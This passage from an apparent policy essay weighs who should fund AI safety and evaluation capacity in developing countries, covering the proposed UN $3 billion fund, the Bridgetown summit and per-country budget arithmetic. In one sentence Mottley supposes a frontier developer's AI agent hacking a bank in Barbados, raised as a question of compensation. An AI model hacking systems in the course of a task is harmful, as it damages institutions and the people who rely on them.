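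- How much harm in Z comes from failures that only local people would notice, and do other countries have the same problem? If Z's neighbours share its language and expect another 40 units of harm from the same failures, an institute that prevented a quarter of all of it would be worth 15.
- Will Z's government keep paying when the grant ends? If it won't, much of the money may go on setting up an office that soon closes. If it would have founded the institute anyway, the grant mostly crowds out Z's own spending.
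- Does an agreement need Z's consent or access to data centres in Z? If so, the institute may be worth more than its effect on harm in Z suggests.

None of these answers follows from whether Z is rich or poor. A fund could investigate most of them cheaply, for example by paying a few native speakers to test existing models for a month. If the speakers find problems that the developer didn't know about and is willing to fix, the case for an institute gets stronger, though the fund might find that the native speakers are enough.

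### Who should pay

In February 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed a $3 billion global fund to build AI capacity in developing countries. Anews' *UN chief calls for $3B global AI fund to support developing nations* (2026) reports his argument that this is less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, and that technology companies would also benefit as more people used AI. The Bridgetown summit repeated the call for investment in November, but Berliner Zeitung notes that the hosts' final declaration contained no firm financial commitments and named no donors. The newspaper also found no evidence that Washington or Beijing had agreed to join.

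People at the summit had different ideas about what the companies owe. Mottley said a frontier developer should have to pay if one of its AI agents hacked a bank in Barbados. A country could have a claim to such compensation even if spending the money there did relatively little good. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, admitted that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety" but said the global South needed to adopt it more quickly.

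In a white paper described by Gulf News, the Emirates Foundation and the consultancy Oliver Wyman argue that philanthropic donors should pay for local-language data and independent evaluation because investors and governments often won't. Some developers already fund public safety work abroad. OpenAI has put £5.6 million into the AI Security Institute's alignment fund, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. But companies choose who receives their voluntary gifts, so Barbados can't rely on getting one.

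Capacity-building can win customers for AI companies as well as protect people, so it is also unclear who benefits. Guterres's fund would pay for skills, data and computing power, and a country that uses the money to adopt foreign models could end up more exposed to their failures. A donor who cares about safety should therefore ask how much of the fund would go to testing and incident response.

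If it were 5%, or $150 million, an equal split among the 134 developing countries that Oweke represented would give each a one-time payment of about $1.1 million, a tenth of CAISI's annual budget. That is probably too little to start an institute that lasts. If the UN network's 27 centres split the money instead, each would get about $5.6 million, which could pay for a real team if neighbouring countries were willing to share one.

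Participants in Bridgetown similarly proposed that governments, companies and philanthropies give countries a basic level of access to computing power through regional pools of chips (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme are being more selective with their AI initiative, which covers much more than safety, and are starting with five countries (Whitehead, *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*, 2026). The other countries have to wait, but the two organisations can find out what works before they spread the money across the continent.
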